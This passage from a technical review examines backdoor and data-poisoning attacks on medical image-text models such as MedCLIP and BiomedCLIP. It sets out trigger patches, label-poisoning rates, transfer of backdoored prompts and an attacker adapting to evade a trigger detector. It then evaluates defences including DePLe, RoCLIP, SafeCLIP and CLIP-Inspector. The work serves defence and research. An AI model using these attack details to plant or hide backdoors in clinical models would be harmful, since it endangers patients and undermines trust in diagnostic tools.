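The four models allow a rough comparison of training methods. Wang and colleagues trained MedCLIP by label matching, whereas BiomedCLIP, PLIP and QuiltNet learned from images with accompanying text, which for BiomedCLIP were figures and captions from scientific articles. If label matching generally made models easier to backdoor, MedCLIP should have been the easiest of the four to attack.

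BAPLe's own results cannot show such a difference. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on the chest X-rays with both models, so their success rates could differ by at most one percentage point.

BadNets, which uses a fixed patch as its trigger, succeeded 28 to 51% of the time on MedCLIP, which was trained by label matching, and 94 to 100% on the caption-trained BiomedCLIP. Two other fixed triggers, one that slightly warps the image and one that alters its frequencies, were also more successful on BiomedCLIP with all three datasets. The two tissue models, both trained on captions, also differed a great deal. On Kather, BadNets succeeded 60% of the time with PLIP and 15% with QuiltNet. These results do not fit a ranking that puts label matching below caption training on security.

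MedCLIP's lowest attack success rates might be due to chance. BadNets scored 51% on the two-class COVID-19 task, where a model unaffected by the patch would score 50% if images already in the target class counted, as with the patch attacks on RSNA in the MedCLIP study. BAPLe++ excludes such images from its own measurements, but it copied the BadNets figures from the 2024 paper, whose definition does not mention excluding them.

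If the 2024 team did exclude the target class's own images, the baseline would be roughly MedCLIP's error rate of 18%, and 51% would indicate a weak backdoor. The test with two images per class supports this reading. PLIP classified 90% of ordinary images correctly in that test but put only 0.8% of triggered images in the target class, which would be hard to explain if that class's own images counted. The attack success rate of a clean prompt would answer the question directly, but both papers leave that entry blank.

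But the comparison does not show that label matching is safer, because the models also differ in their training data and encoder designs. MedCLIP's training images were all chest X-rays, including some from MIMIC-CXR, which also supplied one of the test sets, while BiomedCLIP was trained on many kinds of images.

The stage of the attack matters even more. BAPLe starts after pretraining, when label matching is already over, and both models then learn from images with ordinary class labels. The experiment therefore measures how a finished encoder responds to a trigger, not how a false record spreads through training. When the BAPLe team retrained the whole model with the fixed patch, BiomedCLIP was still easier to attack on every dataset, but its lead shrank from 47–72 points to 5–31 points.

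These results may arise because MedCLIP's image encoder responds little to marks unrelated to its 14 findings. Jin and colleagues had observed that it gives an X-ray nearly the same embedding with and without a trigger. Figures in scientific articles often contain arrows and letters that the captions refer to, so BiomedCLIP may have been trained to detect such marks. A prompt can exploit only what a frozen encoder already detects, whereas retraining can make the encoder detect more. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. MedCLIP's weak response to fixed patches did not protect it against BAPLe, which could search for a pattern that worked.

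### Moving a backdoor to another model

People may use a prompt from a public site with a model other than the one it was made for. BAPLe++ studies this by training a prompt and trigger on one model and using both, unchanged, on another. It tests transfer in both directions between MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP, and between PLIP and QuiltNet.

They measured the loss of strength as the backdoor accuracy difference, or BAD:

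$$\text{BAD} = \text{success of an attack made for the new model} - \text{success of the transferred attack}$$

A value near zero means the attack was almost as effective after the move as before it. A second measure, the clean accuracy difference (CAD), is the same comparison for ordinary images.

Backdoors transferred from MedCLIP to BiomedCLIP with a BAD below 0.1. Since attacks made directly on BiomedCLIP succeed almost every time, the transferred ones must still have succeeded roughly 90% of the time or more. Backdoors transferred from BiomedCLIP to MedCLIP became much weaker. BAPLe++ does not explain this asymmetry, but the asymmetry is consistent with the results for fixed triggers. BiomedCLIP reacted to nearly any patch, so it may also react to a pattern made for another model, while MedCLIP seems to need a trigger made for it.

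Transfer between PLIP and QuiltNet depended more on the dataset than on the direction. It was weakest on Kather and strongest on DigestPath, where the BAD was close to zero. However, clean accuracy also fell substantially on DigestPath, which makes the result harder to interpret. If a transferred prompt pushed most images into the attacker's class even without a trigger, the BAD would be small even though the trigger had little effect. Measuring how often images without the trigger were assigned to that class under the transferred prompt would distinguish this from a backdoor that transferred well.

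The most dangerous transfers are those in which both differences are small, because a drop in clean accuracy could give the attack away.

### DePLe, a repair for the prompt

BAPLe++ also introduces a repair called DePLe (Defense via Prompt Learning). DePLe trains a new prompt on clean labelled images while pushing it away from the suspect prompt. The defender does not need to know the trigger or change the model.

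For each of the c classes, let t′_i be the suspect prompt with the class name and t_i the new prompt with the same name. The text encoder f_T turns both into embeddings of length 1. DePLe measures how far apart they are on average:

$$L_{fd} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\lVert f_T(t'_i)-f_T(t_i)\rVert^2$$

It then looks for the new prompt that minimises

$$L = L_{ce} - L_{fd}$$

where L_ce is the usual classification loss on the clean images. The minus sign rewards distance from the suspect prompt.

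Because the embeddings have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. It is 0 if they are identical, 2 if they are at right angles and 4 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose one candidate prompt has a classification loss of 0.4 and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the suspect prompt for every class. Its distance term is 0.2, which is subtracted from the classification loss to give a total loss of 0.2. Another candidate has a classification loss of 0.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, so its distance term is 1 and its total loss is −0.5. DePLe's training minimizes the total loss, so it favors the second candidate, which classifies slightly worse but is farther from the suspect prompt.

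The team applied DePLe to all 12 BAPLe backdoors. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | COVID-19 | 99.6 | 5.1 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| MedCLIP | RSNA | 99.5 | 33.4 | 61.0 | 68.0 |
| MedCLIP | MIMIC-CXR | 99.1 | 19.2 | 47.2 | 50.5 |
| BiomedCLIP | COVID-19 | 100.0 | 54.4 | 84.1 | 83.4 |
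| BiomedCLIP | RSNA | 99.9 | 30.8 | 63.6 | 57.7 |
| BiomedCLIP | MIMIC-CXR | 99.6 | 42.5 | 36.8 | 35.9 |
| PLIP | Kather | 98.2 | 21.2 | 87.8 | 94.3 |
| PLIP | PanNuke | 96.4 | 46.6 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| PLIP | DigestPath | 96.8 | 36.9 | 90.2 | 90.7 |
| QuiltNet | Kather | 95.5 | 66.6 | 89.3 | 96.2 |
| QuiltNet | PanNuke | 90.5 | 51.6 | 81.0 | 86.9 |
| QuiltNet | DigestPath | 82.0 | 66.4 | 90.3 | 90.5 |

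With DePLe, average attack success across the 12 cases fell from 96% to 40%. Clean accuracy rose in nine cases and fell in three, all of which used BiomedCLIP. DePLe worked best for MedCLIP on the COVID-19 images, where attack success fell to 5.1%. On Kather, QuiltNet still assigned two thirds of the triggered images to the attacker's class, so it was not repaired, even though its accuracy on ordinary images had risen to 96.2%.

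The new prompt was trained only on clean images, so the remaining attack success probably comes from the trigger. BAPLe had shaped the trigger to affect the frozen image encoder, which a new prompt does not change. Even the 5.1% success rate may be a sign that the trigger still has an effect. After the repair, MedCLIP misclassified about 17% of ordinary COVID-19 images. If it had ignored the trigger, and the two classes were about equally common, the success rate should also have been about 17%. The lower rate suggests that the trigger still affects how the model classifies images, but now pushes them away from the attacker's class.

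### What the tests of DePLe leave open

DePLe requires labelled images that the defender knows to be clean. A hospital that sent its own images to a dishonest company would still have the originals, so it could realistically meet this requirement. A hospital would find it harder if it had downloaded a prompt because it had no labelled images, or if its own labels might be false. The tests used 32 images per class and did not show how well the repair works with fewer.

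A hospital with clean labelled images could also discard the suspect prompt and train an ordinary one. BAPLe++ reports that training prompts without the distance term removed the improvement in clean accuracy, which is a good reason to think the term helps with ordinary images. But the paper does not report how often the trigger worked against those prompts, so it is unclear how much of the drop in attack success comes from DePLe's distance term and how much from training a new prompt on clean data.

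A hospital without labelled images can filter each image before classifying it. Filters reduced attack success less than DePLe did in nine of the 12 cases, although JPEG compression did better than DePLe on both measures for QuiltNet with DigestPath.

DePLe also assumes that the model itself has not been compromised. If an attacker has altered the encoders, moving away from a suspect prompt may not remove the backdoor. *Neural Antidote* (2025) uses prompt learning to address this problem.

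None of the attackers in these tests knew about the DePLe repair. DePLe relies on the suspect prompt to identify which region to avoid, and the attacker chooses that prompt. An attacker who expected the hospital to use DePLe could plan for it or concentrate on a trigger that works with many different prompts. BAPLe++ leaves attackers who adapt to future work, so the 40% average applies only to attackers who do not expect the repair.

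## Screening training data and limiting the effect of false matches

DePLe repairs a prompt that is already suspect. A developer who trains a model can act earlier, by removing false records from the data or training so that they have less influence. These measures can stop an attacker who contributes records to a collection, but not one who runs the training or republishes an altered model.

Researchers designed most of these defences for web images with captions. Several compare each image with its own caption, but MedCLIP's training has no such caption to check. Others use only the embeddings or only the labels and should be easier to adapt.

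### Finding poisoned images by their neighbours

Huang and colleagues tested a range of triggers on CLIP and built a detector for the poisoned images that needs neither class labels nor knowledge of the trigger. The developer trains an ordinary CLIP model on the suspect data, then examines where each image's embedding lies relative to the others.

A trigger is a strong signal, so training moves triggered images into their own region, far from ordinary images. Triggered images are also rare. If 0.01% of the data is poisoned, a triggered image in a random batch of 1,024 will be the only one about 90% of the time. Its nearest neighbours in the batch are then distant clean images, whereas a clean image usually has similar images nearby.

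The simplest detector measures the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour, written k-dist, with k = 16. A second detector, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF), compares that distance with the same distance for each neighbour:

$$\text{SLOF}(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here q is the image under test and NN_k(q) is the set of its k nearest neighbours. If a triggered image is 0.9 away from its 16th neighbour, and each of its neighbours is 0.6 away from its own 16th neighbour, the triggered image scores 1.5. An image scores about 1 if its surroundings are as crowded as those of its neighbours. A third detector, DAO, raises each ratio to a power that depends on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

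The program is fast because it compares each image with a random batch of 2,048 image-caption pairs instead of the whole collection. It screened 2.3 million pairs in about 15 minutes on four data-centre graphics cards, while two older methods took 4.1 and 11.2 hours. These times exclude training the first model, which took about 100 hours of graphics-card time. After screening, the developer has to train again on the cleaned data, so the defence roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

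### How many poisoned images the detector finds

With a ResNet-50 encoder, DAO's AUC for telling poisoned images from clean ones ranged from 97.1% to almost 100% across ten attacks, compared with 70.8% to 98.2% with a vision transformer. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest cleaning the data with ResNet-50 and then training whichever encoder the developer wants.

Poisoned images are so rare that many flagged images are clean, even when the detector's AUC is excellent. For the patch trigger with ResNet-50, a threshold that caught 95% of the poisoned images also flagged 0.28% of the clean ones, or about 6,400 clean images for some 220 poisoned ones.

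Huang and colleagues avoided choosing a precise threshold by removing the 10% of pairs with the highest scores. After retraining, attack success was below 1% for seven of nine attacks, 9.6% for a colour filter, and 15.0% for a combination of three triggers with three target classes. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about one percentage point. Removing 1% of pairs was enough to stop the patch attack, and removing 5% stopped most of the others.

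Web data can lose a tenth of its pairs without much harm partly because it contains so many useless ones. The detector gave high scores to placeholder pictures that read "this image is no longer available" but still had their original captions. Outliers in a hospital archive may include badly exposed X-rays, which a developer would want to remove, but probably also rare diseases. Ma and colleagues found that methods for handling wrong labels tend to discard rare diseases for a similar reason. Removing 10% of MIMIC-CXR would discard about 37,700 images, and someone would need to check which patients they came from.

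### Higher poisoning rates and label matching

The detectors depend on poisoned images being scarce. Huang and colleagues raised the share of data with the patch trigger and measured the AUC again:

| Share poisoned (%) | k-dist (%) | SLOF (%) | DAO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 10 | 95.4 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| 10, with k = 256 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

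When 10% of images are triggered, a batch of 2,048 contains about 205 of them, so the 16 nearest neighbours of a triggered image are probably all triggered too. SLOF then compares the image with similar ones and gives it a score near 1. Raising k, the number of neighbours, to 256 brings clean images into the comparison. But this crowding can't be the whole explanation, because detection was still perfect at 1%, where the batch would already contain about 20 triggered images, more than the 16 neighbours.

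BadMatch used a poisoned share of 5 to 20%. At 20%, a batch would hold about 410 triggered images, and even k = 256 might not reach beyond them. An outside contributor could supply a fifth of a small medical collection, but probably not of a large one.

Label matching may also weaken the detector's signal at low poisoning rates. MedCLIP pulls a mislabelled image towards a whole class, and if that class is "no finding", the triggered images could end up among many normal X-rays instead of in an empty region. Huang and colleagues' tests used the target "banana", which surely makes up a much smaller share of a web collection than "no finding" does of an X-ray collection. Running the detector on a MedCLIP model after BadMatch could settle the question, but nobody appears to have done so.

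### RoCLIP: letting similarity choose the text

RoCLIP keeps every record and weakens the link between a poisoned image and its caption. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) base the method on their observation, in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, that poisoned pairs become similar more slowly than clean pairs early in training. Other deer pictures with deer captions help the model match a clean deer picture to its caption, but they don't help it match a deer to a caption about a truck.

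In every third pass through the data, RoCLIP ignores each image's own caption and matches the image with the most similar caption in a random pool 2% the size of the collection. A deer image falsely captioned as a truck will usually be closest to a caption about deer, or at least not about trucks, so that pass doesn't reinforce the false pair. The other two passes use the ordinary loss because the pool's matches are unreliable, especially at first.

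On a million web pairs, RoCLIP cut the success rate of a patch attack from 78% to 0%, and that of attacks on single chosen images from 93.75% to 12.5%. RoCLIP also crops, blurs and recolours the images and changes words in the captions, so the pool was not responsible for the whole reduction. A smaller experiment with 100,000 pairs separated the effect of the pool from that of these changes. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier, trained on top of the frozen encoder, on photographs of ten kinds of object.

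| Training | Patch attack success (%) | Single-image attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 42.3 | 75.0 | 62.1 |
| Altered images and captions only | 0.3 | 12.5 | 72.9 |
| Pool only | 0.7 | 0 | 60.1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 67.1 |

Altering the data alone stopped the patch attack and improved accuracy. The pool stopped the remaining attacks on single images but reduced accuracy somewhat.

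RoCLIP and MedCLIP both match an image with text that was not written about it. RoCLIP chooses the text by learned similarity, which depends on what the image shows, so this relaxed matching defends against false captions by discarding them. MedCLIP chooses the text by the stored label, so relaxed matching leaves it vulnerable to false labels, which select unsuitable text in every pass.

A label-matched model could also be trained with some sentences chosen by similarity. This might work against BadMatch, because Jin and colleagues found that the original MedCLIP gives an X-ray nearly the same embedding with and without a trigger. At the start of fine-tuning, a similarity search would therefore tend to select text about the patient's actual condition. Once the model had learned the trigger, the search would select the attacker's text instead, so the defence would have to be in place from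 the start. The defence would also introduce errors, because MedCLIP misclassifies many X-rays and the search would often choose text about the wrong disease.

### SafeCLIP: training on the pairs that agree

The same team's next defence sorts the pairs by how well image and caption agree. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, call it SafeCLIP. It has four steps:

1. For five passes, the image encoder learns from images alone and the text encoder from captions alone. Similar images cluster together, and so do similar captions, without any false pair linking the two.
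2. One pass with the ordinary loss, at about a hundredth of the usual learning rate, loosely connects the image clusters with the caption clusters.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity of every pair and fits two overlapping bell curves to the results. A pair counts as safe if it belongs to the higher curve with a probability above 0.9.
4. Training continues with the ordinary loss on the safe pairs only. The encoders still learn from the remaining images and captions, but separately. The safe set grows by one percentage point of the data after each pass.

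SafeCLIP's first safe set contained 11.4% of a collection of a million pairs, and 0.000375% of that set was poisoned, compared with 0.05% of the full collection. The method added about 30% to training time. In its developers' tests on four collections, no attack succeeded more than 5% of the time, and average accuracy was slightly higher than ordinary CLIP's.

Huang and colleagues got much worse results when they tested both defences against their own set of attacks. The table shows attack success rates in percent, using ResNet-50.

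| Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Removing 10% by DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Patch, with true captions | 95.0 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.0 |
| Colour filter | 78.7 | 14.6 | 54.5 | 9.6 |
| Slight warping | 83.8 | 13.4 | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| Faint overlay | 75.9 | 51.4 | 53.6 | 0.6 |
| One chosen image, no trigger | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

SafeCLIP's developers had reported 0.3% for the faint overlay on data from the same source. The two teams used different overlays, poisoning rates and training lengths, and Huang and colleagues were comparing SafeCLIP with their own method. The last row comes from a single image, so each result could only be 0 or 100. RoCLIP also reduced clean accuracy from about 17% to between 12% and 13% in most of these tests, a loss that SafeCLIP avoided.

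SafeCLIP also acknowledges that it could not separate most poisoned pairs from clean ones at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. BadMatch used a poisoning rate at least ten times as high.

### Comparing an image with its label

SafeCLIP's test cannot be used on images without captions. Even with captions, it is not fully dependable, because *When Modalities Fail to Tango* shows that the similarity scores of clean and poisoned pairs overlap heavily. The paper's detector, CASCADE, therefore adds a second test, which checks for captions that resemble those of the most suspicious pairs. To catch every poisoned pair, CASCADE wrongly flagged 5.79% of clean pairs on average. The second test would not help with MedCLIP either, because an attacker who changes only image labels leaves all the texts genuine.

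The closest substitute is to ask whether a separate image classifier agrees with the stored label. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, do this for ordinary photographs, with CLIP as the classifier. If CLIP gives label y_i a probability of p for image x_i, the image's score is

$$S_i=-\log p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

A method called CGD gives each image a score that rises as the probability of its label falls. A label with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.02 scores 3.91. CGD treats the images with the highest scores as suspect, then retrains the model to keep what it learned from the clean images and unlearn the labels of the suspect ones. With 5% of a photograph collection poisoned, CGD reduced the average success rate of 11 attacks from 97.2% to 0.2%.

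Some poisoned records have text or labels that fit the visible image, so mismatch checks miss them. CGD therefore adds a second score that flags images the suspect model learns unusually easily.

A chest X-ray collection would need a different classifier, since CLIP does no better than guessing on X-rays. The classifier must not have learned from the same false labels, or it could repeat them. One trained at another hospital would meet that condition, but it might also apply that hospital's criteria for a finding and disagree with many correct labels. CGD reduced attack success to 0.7% even with a version of CLIP that was only 7.5% accurate, which suggests that the classifier need not be very accurate and that other parts of the method produced much of the reduction.

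The labels of similar images offer another check. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, measure whether images that look alike also have similar texts. For label matching, the same calculation could use the lists of findings:

$$A_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\cos(l_i,l_j)$$

N(i) is the set of the k images most similar to image i, and l is an image's list of findings. If eight of the ten images most similar to an X-ray labelled "no finding" are labelled only with pleural effusion, that X-ray's score is 0.2. This version is untested and may work poorly on X-rays, because two images can look alike in build, posture and exposure while the disease occupies a small area.

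TraceGuard combines six measurements and does not require training the model first. Across 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples and 5.4% of clean ones. It also removed data from collections that contained no poison, and it missed some attacks designed with knowledge of the method. It treats a phrase that recurs across many texts as one sign of poisoning. Radiology reports would often trigger this, since thousands of them in MIMIC-CXR consist of the same sentence.

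### Running a second extractor on the reports

Where the original report exists, a second label extractor can check the stored labels without using the images. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) applied this method to CT-RATE, a public chest CT collection. GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, labelled 24,434 reports for 18 findings each. Radiologists then judged a selection of the cases where its label differed from the existing one.

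The radiologists sided with GPT-5.4 over the existing labels in 72 of 97 general disagreements and in 91 of 99 about enlarged lymph nodes. The existing labels evidently contain errors, but accepting every new label would have introduced mistakes in about a quarter of the general disagreements. In a separate test on 100 random reports, a majority vote among several language models came closest to the radiologists' labels. Voting helps only if the models make different mistakes, and they may well share some, for instance on reports with uncertain wording.

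This check suits label matching better than most of the others. If an attacker adds a trigger to an image and changes its label but leaves the report alone, the report contradicts the label. Now that CheXpert Plus has supplied the missing reports, anyone who retrains MedCLIP can rerun the extraction on both of its image collections. If a collection was released with labels but without reports, the hospital that holds the reports would have to do this. The check would not catch a forged report or a genuine one that misses a disease.

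Cleaning should include the test data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a model trained on wrong labels can appear accurate when the test labels have the same errors. Collections labelled entirely by experts avoid this, but many have fewer than 1,000 images.

### Choosing which images experts reread

Of these checks, only rereading the images can correct an error in the report itself, but a random sample is a poor way to find a small attack. If an attacker altered 300 of MIMIC-CXR's 377,111 images, a radiologist who reread 1,000 images at random would have a 45% chance of seeing none of the altered ones.

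Automatically comparing each image with its label can reduce the number of images a radiologist has to reread. Suppose 300 labels in a collection of 100,000 are false, and the comparison flags 90% of the false labels and 5% of the correct ones. The radiologist then has to reread 5,255 images, of which 270 have false labels. That is still a lot of work to find false labels in about 5% of the images, but far less than rereading the whole collection. The radiologist should also look at flagged images in groups, because tampering is hard to recognize from a single image. A small square in the corner of one X-ray is weak evidence, but it is unlikely to be accidental if it appears on 40 images with the same wrong label.

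Records of origin make such patterns easier to find. For each label, the maintainers of a collection could record which hospital supplied the image, which version of which extractor produced the label, and who has changed the label since. If a radiologist confirms that a label is false, the developer can examine everything else from the same source. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, would also reveal whether an image had changed since publication. Such records cannot show that a label was originally correct, and nobody appears to have measured how much they help against poisoning.

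### Giving less weight to suspicious pairs

Training can also reduce the influence of doubtful data without removing it. *Robust Fairness Vision-Language Learning for Medical Image Analysis* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method called Dynamic Bad Pair Mining to retinal scans. Each scan came with its own clinical note, but GPT-4 had summarized the notes, and the researchers were concerned that the summaries might contain errors.

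The method records the average past loss of each batch and works out the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these averages. Batches whose current loss L is within a chosen range around the mean keep a weight of 1. A batch outside the range gets the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(L-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The published formula can increase the influence of a suspicious batch instead of reducing it. For a batch two standard deviations from the mean, the weight is 0.11 if the standard deviation σ is 0.5, but 2.7 if σ is 0.02. Weighting whole batches is also crude, because in a batch of 32 pairs, one false pair can affect the weight of 31 good ones.

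The full system detected glaucoma with an AUC of 70.8, compared with 63.7 for plain CLIP and 67.6 for FairCLIP, an earlier model designed to perform evenly across patient groups. The new system also includes a fairness term like FairCLIP's, so the mining may account for its 3.2-point lead over FairCLIP. Bansal and colleagues reported no experiment with deliberately false pairs.

Loss has been a poor way to detect backdoors in CLIP. Huang and colleagues tested an older method that flags pairs with unusually low loss, and its AUC with ResNet-50 ranged from 28% to 64%, compared with 50% for random guessing. They point out that a pair's loss in contrastive learning depends partly on which other pairs are in the batch.

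Loss would be an even weaker signal of a false match under MedCLIP's published loss function. In a batch of 100 texts, where ten fit the image's true disease and ten fit a false label, a model whose predictions exactly equal the correct soft targets has a loss of 4.53 if the image has the right label and 4.68 if it has the false one. The gap can be much larger under strict pairing. In a batch of two, with similarities of 0.5 for the right report and 0.2 for the wrong one, the loss is 0.01 for a true pair and 4.30 for a false one. Wang and colleagues proposed applying techniques for noisy data to MedCLIP's table of label similarities. Techniques that rely on loss would probably need sharper targets first.

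### Which defences researchers have tried on medical data

Two of the checks have been through tests on medical data, but neither test included a planted attack:

| Defence | Data used in the tests | Planted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Local-density detectors | Web images with their own captions | Yes |
| RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and CASCADE | Web images with their own captions | Yes |
| CGD's image-label check | Photographs with class labels | Yes |
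| Second label extractor | Chest CT reports and labels | No |
| Bad-pair mining | Retinal scans with their own notes | No |

None of these tests used a model trained by label matching, so there is little evidence on whether screening would have stopped the attacks on MedCLIP. The good results on web images are only a reason to try the same methods on X-rays.

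## Testing and repairing a finished model

A hospital that downloads a finished model usually can't see the training data, so it can't screen that data. But it has the model's internal values, its own X-rays and the reports its radiologists wrote about them. It could use these to look for a backdoor, alter incoming images so that a trigger stops working, or retrain the model until it no longer responds to the trigger.

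Jin and colleagues briefly tested three defences on a single poisoned copy of MedCLIP. Newer methods have far better results, but their developers tested them on models for everyday images and text.

### Three defences against one attack

The poisoned copy was the ResNet version of MedCLIP, trained with BadDist and BadMatch to respond to a white square on COVIDX images. The square measures 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image.

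The simplest defence alters each image just before the model classifies it. Jin and colleagues warped the images and applied random changes such as shifts and rotations, hoping the trigger would no longer match what the model had learned. Attack success fell only from 99.77% to 98.13%. This is not surprising, because the trigger was a white square, which remains recognisable after slight distortion. Stronger distortion might reduce attack success further, but it would also make disease harder to recognise, and the researchers do not report clean accuracy under the distortion they used.

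In the next defence, MNTD, the defender trains many small models, half of them clean and half with backdoors, and then trains another classifier to tell the two groups apart. Jin and colleagues kept MedCLIP's original image encoder and trained 100 pairs of simple classifiers on top of it, one clean and one corrupted in each pair. For the test, they trained 20 more pairs, with one classifier in each pair on the clean encoder and the other on the poisoned one. MNTD was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

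That is better than chance but of little use to a hospital. Suppose one in 100 downloaded models has a backdoor, and MNTD correctly classifies 67% of both clean and backdoored models. Out of 10,000 models, it would correctly flag 67 and wrongly flag 3,267, so only 2% of its warnings would be correct.

The experiment may also not have been a fair test of MNTD, because MNTD's training examples had the backdoor in the small classifier, whereas the real attack was in the encoder underneath. All 20 poisoned test cases shared the same encoder, so the 67% describes one backdoored model examined 20 times.

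PatchGuard aims for a mathematical guarantee against adversarial patches. It uses networks with a small receptive field, so each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image and a patch can corrupt only the features near it. PatchGuard masks suspicious-looking features and classifies the image from the rest. For some images, it can prove that no patch up to a given size could change the model's correct prediction. The share of test images with such a proof is the certified accuracy.

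On the poisoned MedCLIP, certified accuracy was 8.5%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell to 36.9%. The same attacked model had classified 79.7% of ordinary images correctly without PatchGuard. COVIDX has two classes, so if they were about equally common, a model that gave the same answer for every image would score around 50% on both measures. (Its certified accuracy would be that high because no patch could ever change its answer.)

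Certified accuracy was probably low because Jin and colleagues kept MedCLIP's encoder and trained only a simple classifier on top. Each feature in an ordinary ResNet-50 draws on most of the image, so a patch can affect nearly all the features, and masking them also removes the evidence of disease. The result therefore reflects a poor fit between PatchGuard and this encoder more than the strength of the backdoor. Certified accuracy counts only the images with a proof, so the attack did not necessarily work on the other 91.5%. The researchers did not report how often the white square succeeded after masking.

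Jin and colleagues conclude in their abstract that current defences are insufficient to detect these threats in the supply chain of medical models, but three quick tests on one encoder, one dataset and one trigger can't support that. Other cases in their own study would probably have given different results. The frequency trigger changes the whole image, so PatchGuard's proof would not cover it, and the patch on RSNA worked so poorly that there was little to defend against. The tests do support the narrower claim that slight distortion won't stop this model from responding to a white square, and that neither MNTD nor PatchGuard works well on it without modification.

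### Reconstructing the trigger

A hospital that doesn't know what trigger to look for can still measure how easily any pattern would push images into a given class. If the model has a backdoor, one class should be much easier to reach than the others. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, April 2026) uses this idea to check models that an outside company has adapted by prompt learning. The method requires the model's internal values, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images, which can be unrelated to the task.

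For each class c, the program searches for a faint pattern δ that makes the images D look like that class. It minimises

$$L(\delta)=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{c'\ne c} l_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]$$

where l_c is the similarity between the image and the text for class c. The part in brackets is the lead of class c over its closest rival. No pixel may change by more than 4 steps on a scale of 255, so the pattern stays almost invisible.

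The program then tries the pattern on other images. In one backdoored model for everyday objects, the pattern for the attacker's class worked on 94.7% of images, while the best pattern for any other class worked on 28.5%. In the clean model, the pattern for the same class worked on 7.5%. A class scores higher if its pattern works on more images and if the search for it was easier, both measured in standard deviations from the average class. If one class's score is high enough, the program reports a backdoor.

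Jindal and colleagues tested the program on 50 models, 40 of them backdoored, and it judged 47 correctly. Calling every model backdoored would have been right 80% of the time. The program caught 38 of the 40 backdoored models and cleared nine of the ten clean ones. Its AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 and 0.687 for two older methods that also reconstruct triggers. A scan of 50 classes took less than an hour on one data-centre graphics card.

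Jindal and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and trains the model so that only the exact trigger activates the attack. This reduced average attack success from 99% to 64%. They count eight of these ten models as detected. They reject one apparent detection because the reconstructed trigger worked on fewer than half of the images, but the same was true of a model they do count, so seven is the more consistent figure.

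None of the ten datasets was medical, and many medical tasks have only two classes, which could defeat the method. The score compares classes with one another. With two classes, such as COVID-19 and no COVID-19, one is always exactly one standard deviation above the average and the other exactly one below, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Under the published formula, the final score could then never exceed 1, so it could not reach the default cut-off of 2. The method did worst on the dataset with the fewest classes, which sorts satellite images into ten kinds of land. It found the right target class in only two of the four backdoored models for that dataset, though Jindal and colleagues attribute this to classes that are hard to tell apart.

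An auditor could avoid this problem by adding other findings to the list, since a model like MedCLIP can compare an X-ray with any text. This approach needs testing, because the detector also performed poorly when the model was already inaccurate, and MedCLIP classifies only about half of the images correctly on some tests.

### Using the reconstructed trigger for repair

Once the program has found a likely trigger, the hospital can add it to its own labelled images, keep the true labels and retrain the prompt component. This teaches the model directly that the trigger means nothing. Jindal and colleagues compared it with retraining on other versions of the same images:

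| Images used for retraining | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 84.4 | 80.6 |
| Clean images | 64.6 | 81.4 |
| Images with a random pattern | 52.7 | 81.0 |
| Images with a pattern for the wrong class | 47.0 | 80.3 |
| Images with the reconstructed trigger | 6.1 | 80.8 |

The row for clean images provides a comparison that the tests of DePLe, the repair for poisoned prompts, left out. In this experiment, at least, more training on clean images was a weak remedy. Retraining with a pattern for the wrong class reduced the attack's success rate by less than half, and only retraining with the reconstructed trigger brought it below 10%.

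The detector also worked on three models with a backdoor in the image encoder, the component that BadMatch and BadDist also target. But Jindal and colleagues did not report repairing those models, and retraining only a prompt component would leave a poisoned encoder unchanged.

### Backdoors triggered by words

A trigger can also be a word. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, describe a detector for this case called AMDET, released in December 2025. It uses a side effect of such backdoors. A text encoder first splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each one its own embedding. Normally these embeddings differ. When a trigger word is present, the encoder pays attention mostly to that word, and the embeddings of all N tokens become alike. The average similarity

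$$\text{Sim}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

then rises to about 0.8.

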